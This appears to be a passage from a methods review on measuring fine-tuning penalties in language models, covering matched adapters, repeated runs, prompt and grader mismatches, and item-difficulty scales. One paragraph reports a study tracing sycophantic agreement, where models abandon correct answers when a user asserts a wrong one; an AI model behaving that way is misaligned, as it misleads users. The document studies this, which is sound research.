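Researchers can separate the effect of the training content from the effect of training itself by also fine-tuning the comparison model, on the same amount of different data. Kaplan's medical-advice experiment did this. Singh used a more symmetrical version to measure how much a model gains from having seen benchmark answers.

Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks in SQL and Python. Each offers four possible values, and the correct one is recorded only in a private list, so nothing in the task reveals it. Singh trained *adapters*, small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained adapter A on the answers to one half of the tasks and adapter B on the answers to the other half, using the same number of training examples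 and the same background text for both.

Suppose that the base model scores *d* on a task, that fine-tuning as such changes this by *g_A* for adapter A and *g_B* for adapter B, and that seeing the answer adds *e*. On a task that A has seen, the score with the exposed adapter minus the score with the unexposed one is

$$(d+g_A+e)-(d+g_B)=e+(g_A-g_B)$$

On a task that B has seen, it is *e* + (*g_B* − *g_A*). The two halves are equal in size, so averaging over all tasks leaves only *e*. Task difficulty cancels, and so does the effect of fine-tuning itself, even if one adapter turned out better than the other. This assumes that the effect of fine-tuning is the same in both halves, which is why Singh balanced them by type of task.

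| Model | Language | Unexposed adapter | Exposed adapter | Effect of exposure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

All four 95% intervals exclude zero, and the gain survived when Singh paraphrased the tasks or changed the names and structures in them. The base models and the unexposed adapters both scored about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. The base models had no ability on these tasks that fine-tuning could damage, so the experiment was an easy test of whether such damage cancels out. Singh trained each adapter with only one random seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

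The same design would work for a fine-tuning penalty. A researcher could run DPO on two copies of an SFT model with the same prompts and answers, but label the preferred answer at random for one copy. If the properly labeled copy lost more on a maths benchmark, the preferences would be responsible. If both copies lost 10 points, the difference would be zero, so the preferences would not be responsible even though the training had done harm. To detect that harm, the researcher would also need to test the original SFT model.

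### Giving every model the same training first

In LeakScale, Singh controlled what each model was trained on. For models that other people have trained, researchers can try to even out the differences by giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy *A* with the equation

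$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

where *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c_e* is the point at which scores begin to rise above the chance level *r*, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. Afterward the lead was small and no longer significant.

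The researchers also produced such a gap on purpose. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data, and these then led the rest by a margin similar to that of the newer models. The lead disappeared when both groups were trained further. The newer models' lead therefore plausibly came from practice with the format and type of question. Results on HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, fit the same explanation. Newer models had no clear advantage on either benchmark until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style.

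Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the idea to base and tuned models in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, first on one labeled example and then on the benchmark questions, where they rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points on mathematics benchmarks. Afterward the lead nearly vanished, although models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

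The 27 points come from scores in the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. Some of the narrowing may therefore be due to using the same test settings for every model. The original gap can't be treated as a difference in reasoning ability alone.

Training both checkpoints on the same practice material can also hide the penalty. If RLHF makes a model worse at short answers, and practice on the benchmark teaches it to give short answers again, the two checkpoints will score alike afterward. That would show that the penalty was easy to reverse, but researchers would still need the scores from before the practice to show that it existed. The result also depends on the practice material. When Wang and Heckel prepared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

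### Repeating the training

With any of these designs, researchers can still mistake an accident of one training run for an effect of the method. Averaging more answers or adding more questions doesn't help, because the weights stay the same. Researchers have to compare several runs.

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) collected 18 post-trained versions of two small base models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most were public reinforcement-learning checkpoints from different groups. Duan examined whether different runs improved on the same competition problems, using only problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. The measure of agreement left out runs that shared a lineage, since a model trained to imitate another will also copy its pattern of gains.

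| | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 156 | 249 |
| Independent runs | 5 | 8 |
| Share of one run's variance common to all runs | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Share due to sampling noise | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Median correlation between two unrelated checkpoints | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation that a prediction can be expected to have with the average gain over all runs. To estimate it, Duan split the runs into halves and correlated the average gains of one half with those of the other. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full average is *R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and the ceiling is √*R*. A ceiling near 0.9 means that the average over five or eight runs is quite stable. The gains from a single run are much less stable, because well over half of their variation is specific to that run and the rest is either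 common to all runs or sampling noise.

The average gain also varied across the ten runs on Qwen2.5-Math, from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. A study with only one run, at either end of that range, would give a misleading idea of what this kind of training usually does.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain what the runs share, because each base model's own success rate correlated only weakly with its average gain (0.19 and 0.29). The two base models' average gains on the same problems also correlated at just 0.25, so what the runs share seems to depend on the particular base model. This is a reason to repeat an experiment on another base model as well as with another seed.

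Agreement between runs can be spurious, however, because every gain subtracts the same estimate of the base model's success rate. If the base model was lucky on a problem, all the runs appear to have gained less on it. When Duan used separate base samples for the two sides of the comparison, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, so the shared estimate accounted for some of the agreement but not most of it.

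The interface had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-Math often failed to end with an answer in the box that the grader checks, and reinforcement learning corrected this. Duan therefore excluded problems where more than a quarter of the base model's attempts failed this way. Including them raised the common share of the variance from 0.36 to 0.87. Repeating the training guards against a fluke in one run, but not against a formatting effect that every run can reproduce. Duan studied gains on problems that the base models rarely solved, so it remains open whether independent runs agree equally well on which problems they get worse at.

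## Matching the prompt, the sampling and the grader

A comparison of two well-matched checkpoints can still be misleading if the prompt, the sampling method or the grader suits one of them better. This can create a false penalty or hide a real one. Using the same interface for both models doesn't remove the problem, because post-training changes which formats a model handles well.

### Prompts that suit one model better

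A base model may not have been trained on the special tokens in a chat template. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that in the base model Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, the embeddings of two chat markers (the lists of numbers that represent them) are all zeros. Its developers trained those embeddings only when they made the instruct version. A tester who used the chat template for both versions would give the base model two tokens it had not been trained to use.

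Other base models have seen the markers but still do worse with a template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two base models on five mathematics benchmarks with several prompts. Its "R1 template" describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering, and its "Qwen template" uses Qwen's own chat markers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

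| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Whether fine-tuning seems to help or hurt can depend on the prompt. If a tuned version of the 7B model averaged 35%, it would be 8.5 points ahead of the base model tested with the Qwen template, but 3.2 points behind the same base model tested with the question alone.

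A template helps some base models answer questions. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama and DeepSeek base models a bare question, the models often continued the text instead of answering, and the R1 template made them answer more often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every bare question. The team suspects that Qwen's developers pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the format familiar. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that the template significantly changed the scores of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base.

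Tuned models have the opposite weakness, since a format that is ordinary for a base model may be unusual for them. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) tested 15 instruct models on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B got 88.5% right without solved examples, but only 67.7% with two solved examples in the same message as the question. The loss ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on the wording of the instructions. Giving the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation raised accuracy from 67% to 89% on questions with the options in their original order. Another instruct model, Falcon3-3B, barely changed. The study included no base models, so its results don't show whether post-training made Llama sensitive to the format. But anyone comparing Llama with its base model using examples in a single message could easily mistake this sensitivity for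 lost knowledge.

A tuned model does not always perform best with its own chat template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without their native chat templates, keeping the prompt content the same. All six were less accurate with the template. Researchers therefore have to test which prompt works best for a model rather than infer it from the model's label.

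### Refusals, answer extraction and sampling

Post-training often teaches a model to decline some requests, and most benchmarks mark a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a base model answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly. The tuned model refuses 10 of them and gets 72 of the other 90 right, so it trails by 8 points. If the base model also got 72 of those 90 right, refusals explain the whole gap. The refusals still matter to a user who needed those ten answers, but the gap is not evidence that the model lost medical knowledge. Researchers can separate refusals from lost knowledge by counting the refusals and comparing the models on the questions that both answered. Leaving out the refused questions for the tuned model alone would bias the comparison against the base model, because the tuned model may refuse the hardest ones.

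Wordy answers create a similar problem. A tuned model may restate the question before answering it. If the extraction rule takes the first number in the output, "Of the 12 apples, Sam gives away 5, leaving 7" counts as an answer of 12. If the tester caps the output at a few dozen tokens, the model may not reach its answer.

Answer extraction can also favor the tuned model, as when reinforcement learning taught Qwen2.5-Math to box its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives other examples. In one study, reinforcement learning raised accuracy far more when the grader accepted only answers in the trained format than when it accepted any readable answer. Xiaomi's developers observed that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly taught their model to suit the answer extractor. A review of seven reinforcement learning papers found that most of them reported lower base-model scores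 than the official ones, partly because of answer format and parsing.

Some researchers avoid extraction by using the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) used a rank-based score, without multiple-choice questions, to compare six base models with their chat versions, and found that the base models generally did better on economics. This method removes the effect of wordy answers, but it still suits the base model if the prompt is ordinary text to continue.

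The models being compared should also get the same number of attempts at each question, because more attempts give a model more chances to be right, and a majority vote over many samples is usually more reliable than a single answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gave the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) the same prompt and the same number of attempts. It also tested a hybrid that samples from the base model but takes the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happens at about 4% of positions. The hybrid got the same number of attempts but used more compute, because it has to run both models for every token.

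### A penalty that survived a change of prompt

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tested whether a better prompt could close a gap between base and tuned models. They were competing in a shared task that required models to recall facts, such as the area of a lake or the winners of an award, without looking anything up. Before choosing a model, they ran a quick test on 100 questions about area. They asked each question in several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers and took the most frequent one. An answer within 5% of the true figure counted as correct.

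The base models received an unfinished sentence, such as "The area of X is". The tuned models received the same kind of unfinished sentence and, separately, a question through their chat interface. If the chat interface had caused the tuned models' low scores, the unfinished sentence should have raised them.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Correct answer among the samples (base → tuned) |
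|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The prompt made almost no difference for gemma-3-27b, whose tuned version was 29 points behind with the chat prompt and 30 points behind with the completion prompt. For gemma-3-12b, matching the prompts widened the gap from 35 points to 40. With 100 questions, a 30-point gap is about five standard errors even without pairing the answers by question, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gaps for the other two models are much less certain, because 8 points is only slightly more than one standard error.

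These accuracies are probably too high. Khalil and Mourad report only the accuracy with the best wording for each version, and they chose that wording on the same 100 questions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with any of five wordings. Each measured score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the highest of the five would be almost 6 points too high on average if their errors were independent. The actual bias is smaller because the wordings are tested on the same questions, which makes their errors correlated. The researchers chose wordings in the same way for every version, but as they point out, this helps a model more when its wordings give very different results. The bias could matter for the 8-point gaps but is unlikely to account for a 30-point gap.

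Their competition entry provides a larger test, with 475 questions on six types of fact. The organizers scored it by F1, from 0 to 1, comparing the model's answers with the correct set. A model gets full marks for returning nothing when no answer exists. The final system used the base version of gemma-3-27b. The researchers prompted it with a few completed sentences followed by an unfinished one, sampled 64 to 256 outputs per question, and kept answers that recurred. Their best system for the tuned version used the chat interface, a detailed prompt with solved examples, and a separate check of each candidate answer.

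The base system scored 0.684 and the tuned one 0.568, a difference of 0.116. The two systems differ in their prompts, sampling and selection of answers as well as in their weights, so Khalil and Mourad also ran the tuned weights through the base model's system, using the training questions to refit the thresholds for keeping an answer. The difference was then 0.085. Changing the weights alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the total difference, and the remaining 0.031 comes from giving the tuned model a different system.

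This split is incomplete because the researchers did not run the base weights through the chat system. If the base weights had scored 0.62 there, the weights would account for only about 0.05 of the difference within that system. The 0.085 also comes from a system built around completion prompts. For example, it cuts off every output at the first line break, so a tuned model that opened with a preamble on its own line would lose its answer. Counts of unusable outputs from each version would show whether this happened often.

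Running both versions through one system also gave them the same number of samples per question. The base system's score rose from 0.622 with 8 samples per question to 0.660 with 64, although the prompt for one type of fact also changed. An unequal number of samples could therefore have created a gap almost half as large as the 0.085.

The same weights-only comparison gave a difference of 0.085 for gemma-3-12b, 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.000 for gemma-2-27b. The tuned gemma-2-27b had trailed by 8 points in the smaller test, so that gap was either partly noise or specific to questions about area. The two larger penalties both come from the Gemma 3 generation, so they are evidence about how Google post-trained those models rather than about instruction tuning in general.

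Khalil and Mourad conclude from the last column of the table that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned." For gemma-3-27b, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples fell from 0.95 to 0.69. But they drew only 8 to 12 samples. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, ten samples will all miss it in about 60% of cases. The drop shows that correct answers became rarer, but not whether the facts are lost or only harder to elicit. Khalil and Mourad also attribute the tuned figures to the chat prompt in the table's caption but to the completion prompt in the text, so it is unclear which prompt produced them.

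### A comparison with several mismatches

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reported even larger penalties for some models. It compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. Each model had 20 attempts at each question and passed if any was correct, a measure called pass@20. On GSM8K, with no solved examples in the prompt, the tuned version of Llama3-70B scored 58.2% and the base version 90.8%.

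Both the base and tuned models got 20 attempts, but the tuned models' attempts were less varied. For the base models, the team used *chain-of-thought decoding*, which starts one answer from each of the 20 likeliest first tokens and then always picks the likeliest next token, so all 20 answers begin differently. For the tuned models, they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and a value this low removes most of it. If one token has a probability of 60% and another 40%, a temperature of 0.05 reduces the second token's chance to about 1 in 3,300. Many of a tuned model's 20 samples will therefore be nearly identical.

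Pass@20 favors models whose attempts vary. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in 20 attempts almost 99% of the time. If all 20 attempts are copies of one answer, its chance of solving the problem is still 20%. Some of the base models' advantage may therefore come from the decoding method.

The output format also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and the team used software to repair malformed output. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out their answers. The GSM8K results suggest that this or some other part of the interface lowered some tuned models' scores. Without solved examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%, while the tuned Kimi-K2, with 1 trillion parameters, scored 67.6%. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be so much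 worse at grade-school maths. With eight solved examples, it scored 95.8%, and the gap between the base and tuned versions of Llama3-70B shrank from 32.7 points to 3.9.

Changing the grader had a similar effect on Math-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Many of its answers are formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that can express the same value in several ways. Munjal and colleagues marked the outputs with a standard grader and another called Math-Verify.

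| Model | Standard grader: base | Tuned | Gap | Math-Verify: base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | −12.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 | 85.2 | 84.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | +7.2 | 53.2 | 56.8 | +3.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 | 89.0 | 88.6 | −0.4 |

For Qwen3-14B, Math-Verify raised the tuned score by 6.4 points and lowered the base score by 3.6, which shrank the penalty from almost 11 points to 0.8. The smaller figure may not be accurate, because Math-Verify also makes mistakes. When the researchers checked some outputs by hand, they found that it had rejected a correct ¼ because the model had used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both graders had rejected the answer "C" because the reference was "(C)" in a text command. Without a larger check by hand, the safest conclusion is that these scores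 don't establish a penalty for Qwen3-14B.

The choice of grader also changes how fragile the tuned models look. The team tested them on problems from Math-Perturb, which alters Math-500-style questions so that a memorized method no longer works. The tuned Qwen3-14B's score fell 38 points under the standard grader but only 16 under Math-Verify. The comparison includes no base-model results on the altered problems, so neither figure shows that tuning made the model more fragile.

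Some of the printed results for MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, look wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, two unrelated models, have identical scores in six of seven categories. These rows probably contain a copying error, so the large gaps calculated from them shouldn't count as evidence. The scores of all eight base models are also identical under two supposedly different prompts, which suggests that the team ran the base models with only one of them.

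Munjal and colleagues say they make no causal claims about instruction tuning and leave identical sampling to future work. They wanted to find out whether base models could compete when paired with a stronger sampling method, and an unequal comparison is reasonable for that purpose. Such a comparison can help someone choose between two complete systems, but it can't show what post-training did to the weights.

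### Choosing prompts when none is neutral

Matching everything may be impossible. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied why models give up a correct answer when a user states a wrong one. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version. Their original prompt included a user's statement beginning "I believe the answer is". A base model has no fixed convention that "I" means the user, so they replaced the statement with a plain assertion of the wrong answer for both models. The instruct model still received its chat template, which the base model lacks.

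They found that the components carrying the user's opinion had more than twice as much effect in the instruct model. The wording was the same, so it can't explain the difference, but the template might explain part of it. Removing the template would have matched the inputs exactly, but it would also have meant testing the instruct model in a format that its users rarely use.

An invented example shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose that two models get the following percentages right.

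| | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 55 |
| Tuned model | 65 | 78 |

Tuning seems to lower the score by 15 points when both models get the plain prompt, and to raise it by 23 when both get the chat template. If each model gets the prompt it scores better with, tuning lowers the score by 2 points. All three calculations are correct, but each measures the effect of tuning under a different choice of prompts.

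Using the same prompt for both models ensures that differences in the input can't explain the gap. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends leaving out the chat template when comparing base and tuned models, because its method for using outputs to trace which models are related was 1 to 3% more accurate without templates. That is a good reason to omit them when tracing a model's ancestry, but weaker evidence for omitting them in benchmarks, since a prompt that makes two models' outputs easier to match may still bring out more of one model's ability.

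Repeating the comparison with a second shared prompt can show how much the result depends on the first. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking of responses. The tuned version agreed more than the base version at every model size, both with a plain prompt and with the chat template. But the size of the difference depended on the prompt, because the template greatly increased the margins of the tuned 3B and 7B models.

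Giving each model its own best prompt comes closer to measuring what each can do. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimizing prompts separately for each model changed the models' rankings, and it recommends this as a standard step. The researchers tested only two optimization methods and did not repeat the runs. The "best" prompt in any such study is only the best one found, so a poor search for one model can still produce a false penalty.

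The search for a prompt must therefore be equally thorough for both models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this with embedding models, which turn text into numbers. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the leaderboard. The same could happen if a researcher spent a week improving the tuned model's prompt and then gave the base model the first one that worked.

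The researcher should also choose the prompts on one set of questions and measure the gap on another, which avoids the selection bias in the 100-question test of factual recall. The chosen prompt may still not be the best on the new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that when several prompts have similar averages, small fluctuations can change their order. If the prompts really are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. A small selection set is a larger risk, because a poor prompt can win on it by luck.

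Reporting every combination requires more testing but hides the least. Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of model results across four benchmarks, with and without two solved examples in the prompt. The better model changed in 16 cases. For instance, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy without examples and 16.6 points ahead with them. Averaging the two settings puts it 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. Averaging produced a single winner in 15 of the 16 cases.

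They therefore set a rule before looking at the results. They average over details that papers don't normally specify, such as the exact wording and the order of the options, and report separately on settings that papers do specify, such as the number of solved examples. They declare one model better only if it leads clearly in every setting. This let them name a winner for fewer pairs, 221 compared with 254 by averaging.

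By the same rule, a researcher comparing a base and a tuned model would claim a general penalty only if the tuned model trails with every reasonable prompt. In the invented example it doesn't, and an honest report would include all four scores. The researcher should fix the list of prompts in advance rather than add prompts until one reverses the result. A sensible headline figure is then the gap between the models' scores when each uses its best prompt, chosen on questions separate from the ones scored, with the full table beside it.

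When the study also has a control task, the researcher should use questions from both tasks to choose one prompt per model, then use that prompt for both tasks.

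## Measuring difficulty and choosing a scale for the gap

Even with matched checkpoints and a fair interface, researchers can misread the gap between two tasks. The target task is often harder than the control, and a training step that weakens a model equally on everything can still lower its score more on one than on the other. To detect this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tuned model. They also need to choose a scale for the losses, because losses that are equal in percentage points can be unequal on another reasonable scale.

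### Measuring difficulty without the tuned model

If a researcher labels every question that the tuned model gets wrong as "hard", the tuned model scores 0% on the hard questions, and the base model, which fails on a slightly different set, scores higher. This gap would appear even if the two models were equally good, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning hurt performance on hard questions. The measure of difficulty therefore has to come from people, the base model or other models.

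*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated tasks by their difficulty for people. It used software bugs with human estimates of the time needed to fix them, programming-contest problems that people had labeled easy, medium or hard, and tasks from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The METR tasks come with the time a human expert would need. No model's training can affect these labels, but difficulty for people doesn't always match difficulty for models. For example, people can count the letters in a word in a few seconds, but language models long had trouble doing so because they read text in tokens.

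In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues used human difficulty to study instruction tuning in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Later models were right more often than earlier ones, but they also gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering, and they still made mistakes on questions people find easy. Size and tuning often changed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of tuning. All the models are also now several generations old.

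The base model's success rate is closer to what a fine-tuning study needs, since it measures how hard an item was for that model before the training step. But the rate is noisy when the model has made only a few attempts, and choosing items by a noisy score causes *regression to the mean*. Suppose a base model has a true success rate of 50% on each of 1,000 items and attempts each one ten times. By luck, it will get eight or more attempts right on about 55 items, and its average score on those items will be about 82%. If the researcher calls these items "easy" and then tests a tuned model that is no better or worse, it will score about 50% on them, an apparent loss of 32 points. On the 55 or so items where the base model got two or fewer attempts right, the tuned model will seem to gain 32 points.

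Real items differ in difficulty, so the bias is usually smaller than this. Researchers can avoid it by using one batch of base-model attempts to choose the items and a fresh batch to measure the change.

Difficulty estimates based on many other models depend less on the quirks of any one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks. For most of these they ran 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts per item. They picked the models from a public leaderboard for chat models, so most of them are probably tuned. A pool of base models would be safer for studying fine-tuning. If post-training commonly makes certain items harder, difficulty estimates from tuned models already include that harm, and another tuned model's failures on those items will seem to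 come from hard questions rather than a fine-tuning penalty.

Controlling for difficulty can greatly change a result. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models of the same design, each trained on web pages from a different year. They sorted multiple-choice items by how much the probability of the question and its correct answer varied across these models. Six other models, tested at the end of their pretraining, scored 7.3 points higher on the third of items with the most variation than on the third with the least. But the yearly models also did slightly better on average on the high-variation items. Adjusting for this cut the gap to 3.7 points, and adjusting for two more measures of how well the yearly models did on each item cut it to 1.4. Some of what the adjustments removed may have been a real effect, but the raw 7.3 points clearly included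 a difference in difficulty.

### How the same loss of ability looks on easy and hard items

Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty with *item response theory*, which researchers in educational testing developed to compare students and exam questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly as

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta-b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

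Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The *log-odds* of success, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), equal θ − *b*, so a one-unit drop in ability lowers the log-odds by one unit on every item. These units are called *logits*. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by finding the values that make the observed results most likely.

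Sun and colleagues prefer this method to an item's average failure rate because difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are. In the simplest version, though, the two methods rank the items identically if every model attempts every item equally often. The main benefits are that the distances between fitted difficulties are more meaningful and that researchers can compare items attempted by different sets of models.

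The S-shaped curve means that the same loss of ability costs very different numbers of points. The table shows a loss of one logit.

| Base model's success rate | θ − *b* before | θ − *b* after | Tuned model's success rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.94 | 87% | 8 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 27% | 23 |
| 5% | −2.94 | −3.94 | 2% | 3 |

The loss of ability was the same across all the items. But a researcher who used the easy items as a control for the medium ones would find an interaction of about −16 points, and might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had damaged something only the medium items require.

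Guessing also changes the curve. On a four-option question, even a model with no relevant ability is right about a quarter of the time, so the probability of a correct answer becomes 0.25 + 0.75σ(θ − *b*). Losing one logit then lowers a success rate of 50% to 37%, rather than to 27% as it would without guessing. This is another reason not to use a multiple-choice benchmark as the control for an open-answer benchmark. Su and colleagues partly correct for guessing by rescaling accuracy as (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), which puts pure guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1.

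A benchmark's score is an average over its items, so the loss it records depends on how many items it has at each difficulty level. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's items are easy enough that the base model gets them right 95% of the time, and it gets the other 20% right half the time. Losing one logit on every item lowers the score by 11 points. With the proportions reversed, the same loss lowers it by 20. Sun and colleagues apply this idea by treating a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty and comparing it with the distribution a researcher cares about. When there is no particular target, they use an even spread across the benchmark's difficulty range. Ten of the 25 benchmarks, including MATH-500, IFEval and the coding set HumanEval, were far from even. Their items would have to move by at least a tenth of the range on average to be evenly spread.

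Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps, stretches of the difficulty range with no items. AIME24 and AIME25, two sets of 30 competition problems each, have five gaps that together cover about half the range. They prove that a benchmark can entirely miss a change that affects only a stretch no wider than the largest gap, however many answers the researcher samples. They had training gains in mind, but the proof also covers losses. It describes a worst case. Under the Rasch model they used to place the items, a change in ability affects items of every difficulty, so no loss could stay inside a gap.

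### When the gap depends on the scale

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the score on one task from 90% to 80% and on another from 50% to 40%. Both scores fall by 10 points, but in log-odds the first loss is exactly twice the second (0.81 versus 0.41, rounded). Errors also grow by a larger proportion on the first task, where they double, than on the second, where they rise by a fifth. A company that wants to know how many more wrong answers its customers will see should use points. A claim that the model lost more of one ability than another requires a scale for ability, which points don't provide.

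In the invented example of general damage, the control fell from 80% to 65% and the target from 60% to 45%, so the interaction in points was zero. In log-odds, the control fell slightly more than the target (0.77 against 0.61). By contrast, in the example where the control fell from 80% to 78% and the target from 60% to 45%, the target fell more on both scales (0.61 against 0.12 in log-odds). These calculations treat all the items in a task as equally difficult. If they aren't, the change in the log-odds of the average score will usually understate the change on individual items, so fitting a model to the item results is better.

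Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described the same difficulty in memory experiments. Suppose people recall fewer words after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the percentage of correct answers relates to the amount of information left in memory, and the shape of that curve is unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves for one set of results. Forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower under the last.

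Psychologists call such an interaction *removable*, because some rescaling that keeps the scores in order makes it disappear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues found in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011) that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of the problem 33 years later. Only *crossovers*, in which the direction of an effect reverses, cannot be removed this way. For fine-tuning, the clearest crossover is a gain on one task and a loss on the other, which no such rescaling can turn into a uniform change. The model tuned for longevity research, for example, gained on the study's main benchmark and lost on GSM8K.

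An interaction can be real even if a change of scale would remove it. In the second invented example, the interaction disappears only on a scale where the fall from 80% to 78% counts as much as the fall from 60% to 45%. A percentage point near 80% would have to count 7.5 times as much as one near 50%, but in log-odds it counts only about 1.5 times as much. A researcher can reasonably argue that no plausible scale is that steep near 80%.

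Three checkpoints and three tasks allow a stricter test than two of each. Loftus gives hypothetical results that would look like this for a base model, an SFT model and an RL model, listed from best to worst.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| SFT | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| RL | 10 | 35 | 55 |

The checkpoints come in the same order on every task, and the tasks come in the same order at every checkpoint, so there is no crossover. If some scale made each score the sum of the checkpoint's strength and the task's easiness, two of the results would predict a third. The base model on task 2 (70) beats SFT on task 3 (65), and SFT on task 1 (45) beats RL on task 2 (35). Adding these inequalities and canceling the shared terms implies that the base model on task 1 should beat RL on task 3. But the base model scores 50 on task 1 and RL scores 55 on task 3, so no such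 scale exists, and a change of scale cannot remove the interaction. With a limited number of items, though, a 5-point difference could be noise. *The monotonic linear model (2024)* presents a more recent approach to testing for removable interactions.

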